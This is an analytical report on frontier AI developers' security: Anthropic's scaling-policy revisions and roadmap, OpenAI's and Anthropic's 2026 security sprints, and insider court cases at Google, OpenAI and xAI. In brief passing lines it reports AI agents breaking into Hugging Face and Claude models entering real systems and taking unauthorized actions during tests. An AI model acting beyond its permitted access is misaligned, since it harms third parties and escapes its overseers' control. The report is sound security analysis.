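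Critics had expected commitments to weaken in this way. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in May 2025, quoted a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who had said a year earlier that voluntary rules work only until competition near human-level AI takes over. The article's example was Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped the promise before releasing Opus 4 and recorded this in the change log for version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A spokesperson replied that the company could not simply change the policy at any time, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose changes and the board has to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process prevents one manager from making a hasty change, but it offers less protection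 against a change that the whole leadership wants.

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic said it would strengthen its protections against the most sophisticated insiders while preparing for ASL-4. When it excluded many more insiders in 2025, in version 2.2, it referred more vaguely to preparations for "higher security levels". Version 3.0 no longer defines future levels by lists of controls. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, could not cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Both recommendations are broader than anything ASL-3 required, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting either unilaterally. The earlier policy had required at least ASL-4 security for the most advanced research models.

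In exchange, version 3.0 requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and describe noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the protections it had previously reported. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

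### The roadmap as a dated record

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments and that it will grade its own progress openly. It promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company could not meet it. The public version leaves out some details, but all full-time employees, the board and the trust can see the full roadmap.

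Two of the security goals matter most here. One was a pair of "moonshot" research projects, including a prototype of how the company's main work would run in an isolated environment under extreme security. The other, called "Leveling up across the board", is a long list of improvements to internal systems. Anthropic recorded these changes in 2026:

| Date of entry | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|
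| 2 April | It had chosen two moonshot projects and started work |
| 5 May | The first phase was now due on 30 September instead of 15 May |
| 29 July | The page had wrongly given the new deadline as 15 September |
| 19 October | It had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the isolated-environment goal |
| 19 October | The wider hardening goal now included data-centre physical security and platform security |

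The May entry is a 138-day deferral, which Anthropic announced ten days before the original deadline. Anthropic said it wanted to use the resources for the wider hardening work, which it expected to do more for safety in the near term. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

This looks more like honest reprioritising than slippage. Anthropic announced the change before missing the date and named the work that would benefit, and its April 2026 hardening campaign makes the explanation more credible. The choice is also sensible, because small fixes to systems in daily use protect today's weights, which a prototype can't do until someone builds the full system. However, doubts about feasibility are a poor reason to postpone a project meant to find out what is feasible. The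 draft SL5 standard, by contrast, puts the slowest work first.

The October entry is harder to accept as a success. Anthropic had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had also listed the necessary controls and begun implementing them. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". Without matching physical security, an isolated network protects well against remote hackers but does little to stop someone from walking in and taking a disk.

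Leaving out the walls and guards may be fair in a study of lost productivity, since most of the loss probably comes from working without an internet connection. But the prototype was an incomplete test of extreme security. Anthropic narrowed the goal after the fact by calling it "broadly achieved", and it was assessing its own work. The other moonshot went better, according to Anthropic. It produced a working check that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, and Anthropic began signing all internal traffic of this kind, which caught one rare and harmless fault.

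Some of the missing physical work may now belong to the wider hardening goal, which gained a section on data centres on the same day. That goal is to complete "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by 1 July 2027. If the list had 50 items and the company finished 40, it would probably have met the goal, but an attacker would need to exploit only one of the ten remaining gaps. The roadmap describes security as a matter of "the weakest link", which is hard to reconcile with a target that allows some weaknesses to remain. One argument for such a target is that a company that has to finish everything may be tempted to keep difficult items off the list.

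The hardening goal's date is also a concern. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the hardening goal is due months later. A separate goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. This might help with the employees that ASL-3 leaves out, although monitoring detects a theft more easily than it prevents one.

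Along with delays, the log shows that Anthropic finished its automated red-teaming goal more than two months early. In 24 to 48 hours, its system matched or beat the best human attempts to get past its biological-weapons safeguards in all 24 comparisons. But in May the company removed its data-retention goal without setting a new one, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. Outsiders therefore have no public date against which to check that work.

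### How other developers wrote their rules

OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its security commitments depend partly on what rivals did. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models that reached a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision after advice from an internal safety group. The company could relax the requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it had to say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

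Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended, but did not require, security levels based on RAND's scale. It also said that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. Meta's framework, from the same month, called for protecting its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, and the commercial condition leaves ample room to reject a control as too expensive.

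In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft aimed to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to prevent theft by motivated attackers not backed by a state. These targets resemble ASL-3, and on paper Microsoft's covered insiders more broadly than Anthropic's did after May 2025. But Microsoft did not define "insider", which made its broad promise easier to make. Greenblatt could criticise Anthropic in such detail partly because Anthropic had written down whom it was excluding.

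### Written rules and actual practice

Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to connect its promises with its actions. The first report, published in February 2026, had more than 100 pages, with an appendix of about two pages on the security of model weights. The second was published on 14 August 2026 and was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than any it had released, so the company's most valuable weights may belong to a model that no customer has used.

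The August report again has an appendix on the security of model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) lists it among the parts of the document that changed because AI is becoming more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. But the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for offensive hacking, so the written policy can be a poor guide to why or when Anthropic strengthens its security.

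The most relevant change on insiders is in Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which has risen from "very low" in February to "low". An AI agent with access to internal systems is also an insider, so the new rating is partly a judgement that one group of insiders has become more dangerous. It doesn't show how likely an employee is to steal the weights, or whether the controls on people with access have improved.

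The report also revealed a failure that the policy documents did not mention. Anthropic had promised to run classifiers, programs that block answers useful for making biological weapons, on its ASL-3 models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers guard against misuse and do not protect the model weights, but the failure is a familiar kind because a required control did not cover one group of people. Nobody had granted a waiver, and the company took eleven months to notice.

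Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, as the blogger thezvi said in *Anthropic Risk Report*, assuming the company had not left out the worst. Policy texts and change logs are good evidence of what a developer promised, when it changed the promise and who had to approve. They would not have revealed the missing classifiers, because the wording of the rule was correct throughout. They also can't show whether the exceptions to ASL-3 security that Anthropic mentioned in May 2025 still apply. That would take a dated list of the exceptions and a test of each control on the people it is supposed to cover.

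## What developers report about clearing their security backlogs

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took many engineers off their usual work to fix security weaknesses and published an account of the effort. These accounts are better evidence of actual practice than a policy is, because they describe work the companies say they have done. But the companies decide what to count and which figures to release.

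### How OpenAI ran its sprint

OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and gave the security work priority over everything except critical business operations. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, more than 250 people took part and covered more than 100 service areas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) cites a later company announcement that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part.

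The company was worried that AI agents had become good at combining weaknesses. A forgotten permission and an outdated program may be harmless on their own, but an agent working for days may use one to reach the other. Old, low-priority items in a backlog can therefore become dangerous even if nobody changes them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that every company's "tech debt", the old shortcuts that nobody has cleaned up, hides significant flaws.

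OpenAI divides the work into five stages, and AI agents do much of the routine work in each:

1. Inventory: agents combine cloud records, deployment settings and ownership records into a list of the company's systems.
2. Discovery: they scan those systems for weaknesses and add the reports that already exist.
3. Validation: they try to reproduce each suspected weakness on a running copy of the software in an isolated environment.
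4. Ownership: they assign each confirmed weakness to a team.
5. Verified repair: they write and test a patch, a person reviews it, and the company deploys it and tests it again.

These stages overlapped. OpenAI's teams started working on urgent problems before the inventory was complete, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

Closing 53 issues that quickly raises the question of why they were still open. OpenAI had begun by gathering existing findings into a shared backlog, so some of the 53 were probably known gaps. If engineers could fix them within a day of being told to, they had stayed open because they were low priority, not because they were hard to fix. But some patches may have been nearly ready, and some issues may have turned out to be duplicates or harmless. OpenAI doesn't give the age of any of the 53 or explain what it counted as closing one.

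OpenAI had difficulty sorting the findings. Its coding agent, Codex, rated their severity, but the early labels were too broad and varied with the instructions Codex received. Codex also produced duplicates, so OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it had improved the filtering. OpenAI eventually identified 37 percent of findings as duplicates.

During validation, an attack fails if the test environment lacks a component that the software needs, which makes the weakness look harmless. OpenAI started with selected services that it could run repeatedly, and dealt with the missing components until it could tell whether an attack had failed because of the test environment. Agents reproduced 19.5 percent of findings this way, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81 percent.

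At OpenAI, people first had to work out which team was responsible for each security issue. OpenAI then gave its agents records of services and their owners, left ambiguous cases to people, and raised the share of accepted assignments to 90.6 percent. It notes that assigning an issue to a team doesn't mean the team has acknowledged it.

Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI reports that engineers rolled back 0.53 percent of the fixes.

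### Merged patches and deployed fixes

OpenAI checked its security fixes and found that some patches its engineers had merged were not running on all its machines. Merging a patch adds it to the shared code, but servers keep running the old version until someone installs the new one.

If an engineer closes a ticket (the entry for a problem in a company's task tracker) when the patch is merged, the records show the repair as finished even if part of the company is still exposed. OpenAI doesn't say how many patches were merged while part of the company was still exposed, or how long the exposure lasted.

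After a small trial, the company expanded its checks and began posting a comment on each fix it had confirmed. It did not let the system reopen tickets automatically, because it was still working out how to allow for deployment delays. That is understandable, since an automatic rule could reopen hundreds of tickets for patches that are still being deployed, but it means a person has to notice when a patch is never deployed.

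OpenAI warns that "ticket movement" does not prove a fix. Its *Defense Factory* page, named after the permanent system that grew out of the sprint, has a chart of urgent and high-priority findings that staff had marked as done or resolved. The caption says that this status is not evidence of an independently verified, deployed repair.

The company lists independent retests of deployed fixes among the benefits of the Defense Factory, but when describing the workflow, it calls the software for those retests "proposed". Readers therefore can't tell how much retesting the company already does, or how many of the sprint's repairs passed a test after deployment.

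OpenAI reports that customers using Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had manually marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, while an automatic process had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI advertises "500K+ Fixed findings" in a graphic on the same page. An automatic judgement may well be right, but it is different evidence from a person's decision, and neither shows that the customer deployed the fix.

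### Why faster patching may help only a little

AI can make writing patches much faster. How much this shortens the period of danger depends on how long a finding waits at other stages. The times in this table are invented and don't describe OpenAI or any other company.

| Stage | Days at first | Days with faster patching | Days with faster routing and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the weakness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
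| Waiting for an owner | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Writing and testing the patch | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Reviewing and merging it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deploying it everywhere | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Total time exposed after discovery | 85 | 76 | 40 |

Writing the patch ten times faster saves nine days, or about 11 percent of the exposure time. Shortening the two long waits instead cuts the exposure time by more than half.

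In the first case, the company could still report a 20 percent improvement, because if engineers closed tickets when they merged the fix, the average ticket would close on day 36 instead of day 45. In both cases, an attacker would have another 40 days after the ticket closed.

Fixing Brockman's own website involved almost no waiting, because he could approve the changes himself and nobody had to find the right team. ChatGPT found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent roughly an hour fixing them. One fix, a protection against forged email, still needed a phased rollout.

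Faster discovery can make the backlog longer. If agents confirm 100 weaknesses a week and the company can deploy only 60 fixes, the backlog grows by 40 a week, however quickly each patch is written. When OpenAI expanded its cyber-defence programme in June 2026, it said that vulnerability reports on their own "do not protect anyone", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Brockman likewise calls producing more findings for people to check an "anti-goal".

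Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software, has published figures for such a queue. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) took these from its public dashboard on 25 October:

| Stage | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in 68 projects | 1,995 | 100% |
| Patches written | 679 | 34% |
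| Patches that the projects accepted | 466 | 23% |

The other 1,316 findings were still waiting for a fix, though not every finding is a confirmed serious flaw. An accepted patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many do. OpenAI's own systems should be easier to fix, because it can order its engineers to do the work, while open-source maintainers decide for themselves what to accept.

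### Why OpenAI's percentages don't combine

OpenAI hasn't published what each of its percentages is a percentage of, so readers can't combine the figures to estimate how many real weaknesses the company found and fixed.

| Figure | What it describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Findings that were duplicates | Whether this covers all findings or only some batches |
| 19.5% | Findings that agents reproduced on running software | Whether duplicates and untestable services count |
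| 0.81% | False positives after validation | How many findings OpenAI checked, and how |
| 90.6% | Accepted ownership assignments | How many findings got this far |
| 0.53% | Fixes that engineers rolled back | Whether this means merged or deployed fixes, and over what period |

The number of findings reproduced depends on which findings the 19.5 percent covers. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, another invented number. They have reproduced 195 if the percentage applies to all of them, about 123 if it applies only to the 630 left after removing duplicates, and 39 if it applies only to 200 findings on services that OpenAI could run in a test environment.

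OpenAI says it keeps both disproven and inconclusive results on file, so some of the other 80.5 percent may be real weaknesses that the agents could not trigger, rather than false alarms.

OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53 percent suggests that patches seldom caused enough trouble for engineers to withdraw them. But a patch can leave a vulnerability open without breaking anything, and engineers may repair a faulty patch with a second one instead of withdrawing it. Exame reports that Trail of Bits found 21 regressions, or things a change had broken or made worse, in more than 130 changes merged by open-source projects, about one for every six changes. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, though none broke a security protection. The code and review process differed from OpenAI's, so these findings don't contradict that rate, but they show why a low rollback rate doesn't mean that few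 patches were faulty.

### Anthropic's campaign from April 2026

Anthropic's security team began a company-wide hardening campaign in early April 2026 because the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using so many autonomous agents that the usual ways of managing access no longer fitted, and the company kept adding infrastructure that needed protection.

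Anthropic put the campaign ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its previous work.

Anthropic lists six results but says little about what its systems were like beforehand. The right-hand column below is therefore inference.

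| What Anthropic did | What this suggests about the earlier state |
|---|---|
| Reduced the human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data | More accounts had lasting access than the company thought necessary |
| Set computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default | On at least some clusters, traffic could leave unless a rule stopped it |
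| Required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating | Some services trusted others without checking |
| Retired legacy configurations and shared internal services | Some older systems had outlived their usefulness or become a risk |
| Tightened the isolated environments that run its workloads | The isolation was looser than the security team wanted |
| Expanded monitoring of individual machines | Staff might have noticed some unexpected behaviour late or not at all |

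The default block on outbound traffic is probably the most valuable of these for protecting weights. Engineers have to ask for a route to be opened, so any route the security team overlooks stays closed. Anthropic had already reported preliminary egress limits in May 2025, so the lack of a default block before April doesn't mean that anyone could have sent the weights out freely. OpenAI made a comparable change later. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cut its research cluster off from the internet after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

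The reduction in standing access is harder to interpret. Anthropic had planned such cuts since October 2024, yet in April 2026 it still had accounts to remove. Some may have belonged to programs that need the weights continuously to answer customers, and others may have been among the exceptions that Anthropic said in 2025 it was still resolving. Or the cuts may mostly have affected access to customer data, which Anthropic reports together with access to weights. Anthropic gives no numbers, so a cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 would fit its description, and so would a cut from 100 to five.

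Most teams met their exit criteria by early summer, two or three months after the campaign began. Like OpenAI's first day, this suggests that much of the work could go quickly once managers prioritized it. But the work on standing access, an older gap, had taken about 20 months by June 2026, counting from the October 2024 plan, and Anthropic did not claim to have finished it.

"Most" is also imprecise: if 20 teams took part, it could mean anything from 11 to 19. The last teams to finish may well have had the oldest or most complicated systems, in which case the share of teams that finished would overstate the share of the risk removed. Anthropic published its account on 31 August but didn't say whether the remaining teams had met the criteria by then, were still working on them or had received waivers. It didn't publish the criteria either.

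Press coverage does not fill these gaps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* repeats the number of engineers and the exit criteria from Anthropic's post.

Anthropic admits that the campaign missed the testing of its models, especially by outside organisations. During such tests, Claude models got into real computer systems. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it reported in July, because a third party had mistakenly left internet access open. That may be right, but every team can meet the exit criteria and the company can still be exposed through a system that nobody listed. OpenAI's decision to begin with an inventory makes sense for this reason, although an inventory of its own systems might not have included a contractor's.

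### OpenAI's follow-up sprint

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced plans for another internal sprint, this time with researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems. The researchers and OpenAI staff will use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that Cathedral had recently entered some of Anthropic's business and HR systems through a programme for finding flaws. On 3 November, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had not given a start date for the sprint.

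Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, said the work would include testing fixes as well as finding weaknesses. That could help with the problem OpenAI found in its first sprint, because an outside firm that retries an attack on the live system can see whether the patch is in place, which is better evidence than a closed ticket. But Cathedral is OpenAI's partner, not an auditor reporting to the public, so its findings will help others judge the repairs only if OpenAI releases them.

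OpenAI has also raised the top reward for outside researchers who report flaws through its bug bounty programme to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). This should bring in more reports, and OpenAI will need to confirm them, assign them and deploy fixes fast enough to keep up.

According to India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*, OpenAI has promised to publish more about its first sprint, covering how it organised the work and which tools it used, with advice for companies and government agencies. That would be useful to other security teams, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal how much of OpenAI's backlog is left.

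OpenAI names Google among the companies exploring a similar approach and links to an example, but that example concerns the Chrome browser rather than the systems where Google trains its models and stores their weights.

### Missing totals, ages and outside checks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many known gaps it had before it started fixing them or how many remained afterwards. Closing 53 urgent issues in a day would nearly clear a backlog of 60 but would barely affect one of 5,000. New issues also turn up during the work, so a company can close a record number and still have more open than it had at the start.

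The accounts don't give the age of the findings either. This matters because an average repair time usually covers only finished repairs. If a company closes 95 new findings in a week each and leaves five open for two years, its average repair time is still seven days. A better report would give the age of the oldest urgent finding still open, which a company can't reduce by fixing easier ones.

The figures in both accounts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI has a commercial reason to present the sprint well, since its account recommends Codex and invites customers to contact their sales representatives. Its remarks about undeployed patches are more believable than its success rates, because a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own process. Anthropic's admission that it had overlooked outside evaluations is believable for the same reason.

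Security teams have good reason not to publish a list of unfixed weaknesses, because it would tell attackers where to look. The number of weaknesses and how long they have gone unfixed are much less sensitive. Patch the Planet publishes its number of unfixed findings while work continues, and a developer could do the same for its own systems without naming the weaknesses.

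## Court cases against employees of AI developers

Court cases reveal details that companies would rather keep private, because prosecutors and plaintiffs have to say who did what and when, and the accused can dispute it. The three cases in this section concern engineers at frontier developers: Linwei Ding at Google, Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI and Xuechen Li at xAI. Only Ding's case has reached a verdict, and no court has found that any of the three took model weights.

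### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential designs for the data centres where Google trains its models. According to the indictment, he copied such material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that it covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival could use these designs to build better data centres for training models, but they don't contain a trained model.

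According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from internal files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor his company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that they also alleged an intern used Ding's badge several times while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, so that he seemed to be at the office.

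Google missed a good chance to find the earlier uploads in early December 2023, when it detected a new one to another personal account. An investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. According to the indictment, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He resigned on 26 December. Google searched his past network activity only after learning, a few days later, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It found a year of uploads, the first made 19 months earlier.

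Questioning did not stop him either. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, so he must have done this after the interview.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). On 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese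 government would benefit.

Ding's theft convictions still stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, well above the recommended range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the sanctions as a response to the theft.

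How much he took is unclear. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at one stage and more than 1,000 at another, and press reports put the page count between 2,000 and 14,000. Infobae, which gives the 14,000 figure, reports that only 105 of those pages contained trade secrets.

Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury did not accept this as a defence, but it may still be an accurate description of Google's access rules. If so, Google's own rules left a gap in its security.

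### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that the device had been there since about 28 September. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

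On 5 October, OpenAI's security staff found a bag holding the employee's wallet, ID and a second recorder, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Investigators also allege that he used AI tools to prepare. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports queries about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacity, and executives' calendars. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife allegedly asked how to build and hide a continuous recorder. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that he used a staff productivity agent for about a month, up to 16 September.

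UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying a report by Fortune, describes other alleged searches, which involved a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and questions to an internal tool about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company HUMAIN. If an engineer on the product team could get answers to such questions, much of OpenAI's internal material was probably accessible to staff.

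Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the indictment of 27 October, which accuses him of intercepting conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment does not accuse him of trade-secret theft or espionage.

In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that the former OpenAI engineer had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. But in a filing on 23 November, they said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his computer, sorted by date and renamed by content, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They believed he had uploaded at least some of them to Dropbox, an online storage service. On his phone, they found a photograph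 of what looked like a confidential term sheet for a partnership.

The next day, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* gives his trial date as 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December.

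In October, early in the investigation, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention the conversations or business documents that prosecutors say he captured.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025, xAI filed a civil suit against Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage outside the company on 25 July, three days before he resigned. It says it discovered this on 11 August while reviewing logs from software meant to detect such transfers. It also says that Li deleted records to hide the copying and admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files.

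All this is one side's account. In September 2025, a judge temporarily restricted Li's work on generative AI at OpenAI, but such an order is a precaution and doesn't decide whether he stole anything. The complaint describes the files in general terms, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they contained.

That September, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away staff to get xAI's secrets. In the suit, xAI accused another former engineer of taking source code. In February 2026, the judge dismissed the suit but allowed xAI to file a new version, because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI. An employee might take files to a new job without the new employer asking for them.

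### The three cases compared

The entries for Alfozan and Li are allegations, and the row on controls is partly inference.

| | Ding, Google | Alfozan, OpenAI | Li, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing | Charged with interception; pleaded not guilty | Sued by his former employer |
| Taken or sought | Chip and data-centre designs | Executives' conversations; business documents | Confidential files about xAI's technology |
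| Legitimate access | Technical documents for his work | Offices and staff AI tools, but not the executive room | Internal files, through his work laptop |
| How long it went on | Nearly a year of uploads | Two days for the device; recordings throughout September | Copying on one day |
| What exposed it | News of his pitch to investors | Staff found the device | A log review after he resigned |
| Control absent or failed | Nothing stopped uploads to a personal account, and nobody noticed them | The room did not keep him out | Software recorded the copying but apparently did not block it |
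| Employer's changes afterwards | None reported | Dismissed him; no new control reported | Went to court; no new control reported |
| Model weights | No | "No indications", says OpenAI | Not specified |

The row on employers' changes is the weakest part of this evidence. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty, so nobody has to prove that Google now blocks uploads to personal accounts or that OpenAI has put a better lock on the conference room. Both companies may well have made these changes, but a conviction or dismissal doesn't itself fix a known weakness.

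### How long discovery took

Google discovered the uploads 19 months after the first one, and xAI says its own discovery took 17 days. OpenAI appears to have been much faster, because its staff found the recorder about two days after someone plugged it in.

The two-day figure is probably too low. Prosecutors say the recordings on Alfozan's computer date from throughout September, but the device was installed on the 28th, so it cannot have made the earlier ones. If they are right, he had been recording by some other means for up to four weeks before anybody noticed. Some of the recordings may be of meetings he attended legitimately, which would still be a problem but would not show that he had bugged the executive room all month.

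It is unclear from the Justice Department's summary whether OpenAI found the recorder in a planned search or by luck. Sweeps for surveillance devices were part of Anthropic's plans in 2024 and are among the measures in RAND's SL3 framework. The difference matters because finding the device in a planned sweep would mean that OpenAI's control worked, while finding it by luck would mean that another recorder could stay in place for months.

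OpenAI credits its AI models with helping to trace the device to Alfozan after people had found it. But the company also had camera footage, and nobody outside it has confirmed how much the models contributed. Alfozan allegedly last asked about rooms and calendars on 16 September, 12 days before the device was installed. There is no report that his questions raised an alarm, which isn't surprising because anyone booking a meeting may ask how many people a room holds.

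In Ding's case, Google could reconstruct a year of uploads once it looked, so it had kept the necessary records all along. But it had no person or program reading them. The obvious time to check was the December interview, because an employee who has just sent internal files to one personal account may have sent others before. Checking would have taken an analyst perhaps a few hours.

Both Google and xAI made their main discovery after the employee had resigned, which supports checking everyone who leaves. But Ding's main uploads had ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a check of his last 30 or 90 days would have missed them. Li's alleged copying took place three days before his resignation, and almost any departure check would have covered it, but xAI didn't look until he had been gone for two weeks. A check before the last day at least lets the company recover the laptop and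 ask questions while the person is still an employee.

Egress limits would not have helped much in any of these cases. If Ding's 1,000 files averaged 1 megabyte each (an invented figure), he could have sent them all out in under three hours with a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. A recorder in a conference room can pick up a conversation without using the company's network. It may later need a connection to send the audio out, but whoever planted it could instead come back and collect it.

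### Why the cases give no rate of theft

An insider's theft reaches court only if the employer discovers it, decides to pursue it and has enough evidence. A company that has lost secrets may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, especially if a trial would reveal how poor its security was. In a hypothetical example, if companies detected half of all thefts and took half of those to court, three cases would imply 12 thefts. If they detected one in ten and took one in five of those to court, three cases would imply 150. The court papers contain no information that helps to choose between these estimates.

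The detected cases are also unlikely to be typical. Ding publicly pitched a rival company, Li left for a competitor, and whoever planted the recorder left a physical object that could be found. An employee who copies documents for a foreign service and stays in the job does nothing similar to alert the employer. The average delay in known cases therefore probably understates the average for all thefts, because the longest-running ones are still going on.

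A verdict can also be a poor measure of the harm. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage because of doubts about what he knew and intended, but Google's files had left the company either way. Trials are also slow, and the jury heard in 2026 about uploads from 2022 and 2023, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether the same method would work at Google today.

### The dispute over screening and monitoring staff

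After Alfozan's arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The case for closer screening is that foreign governments want what these companies have and can approach employees through family, money or career offers. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed programme to attract technical talent. A company would want to know about either contact, even if the employee had done nothing wrong.

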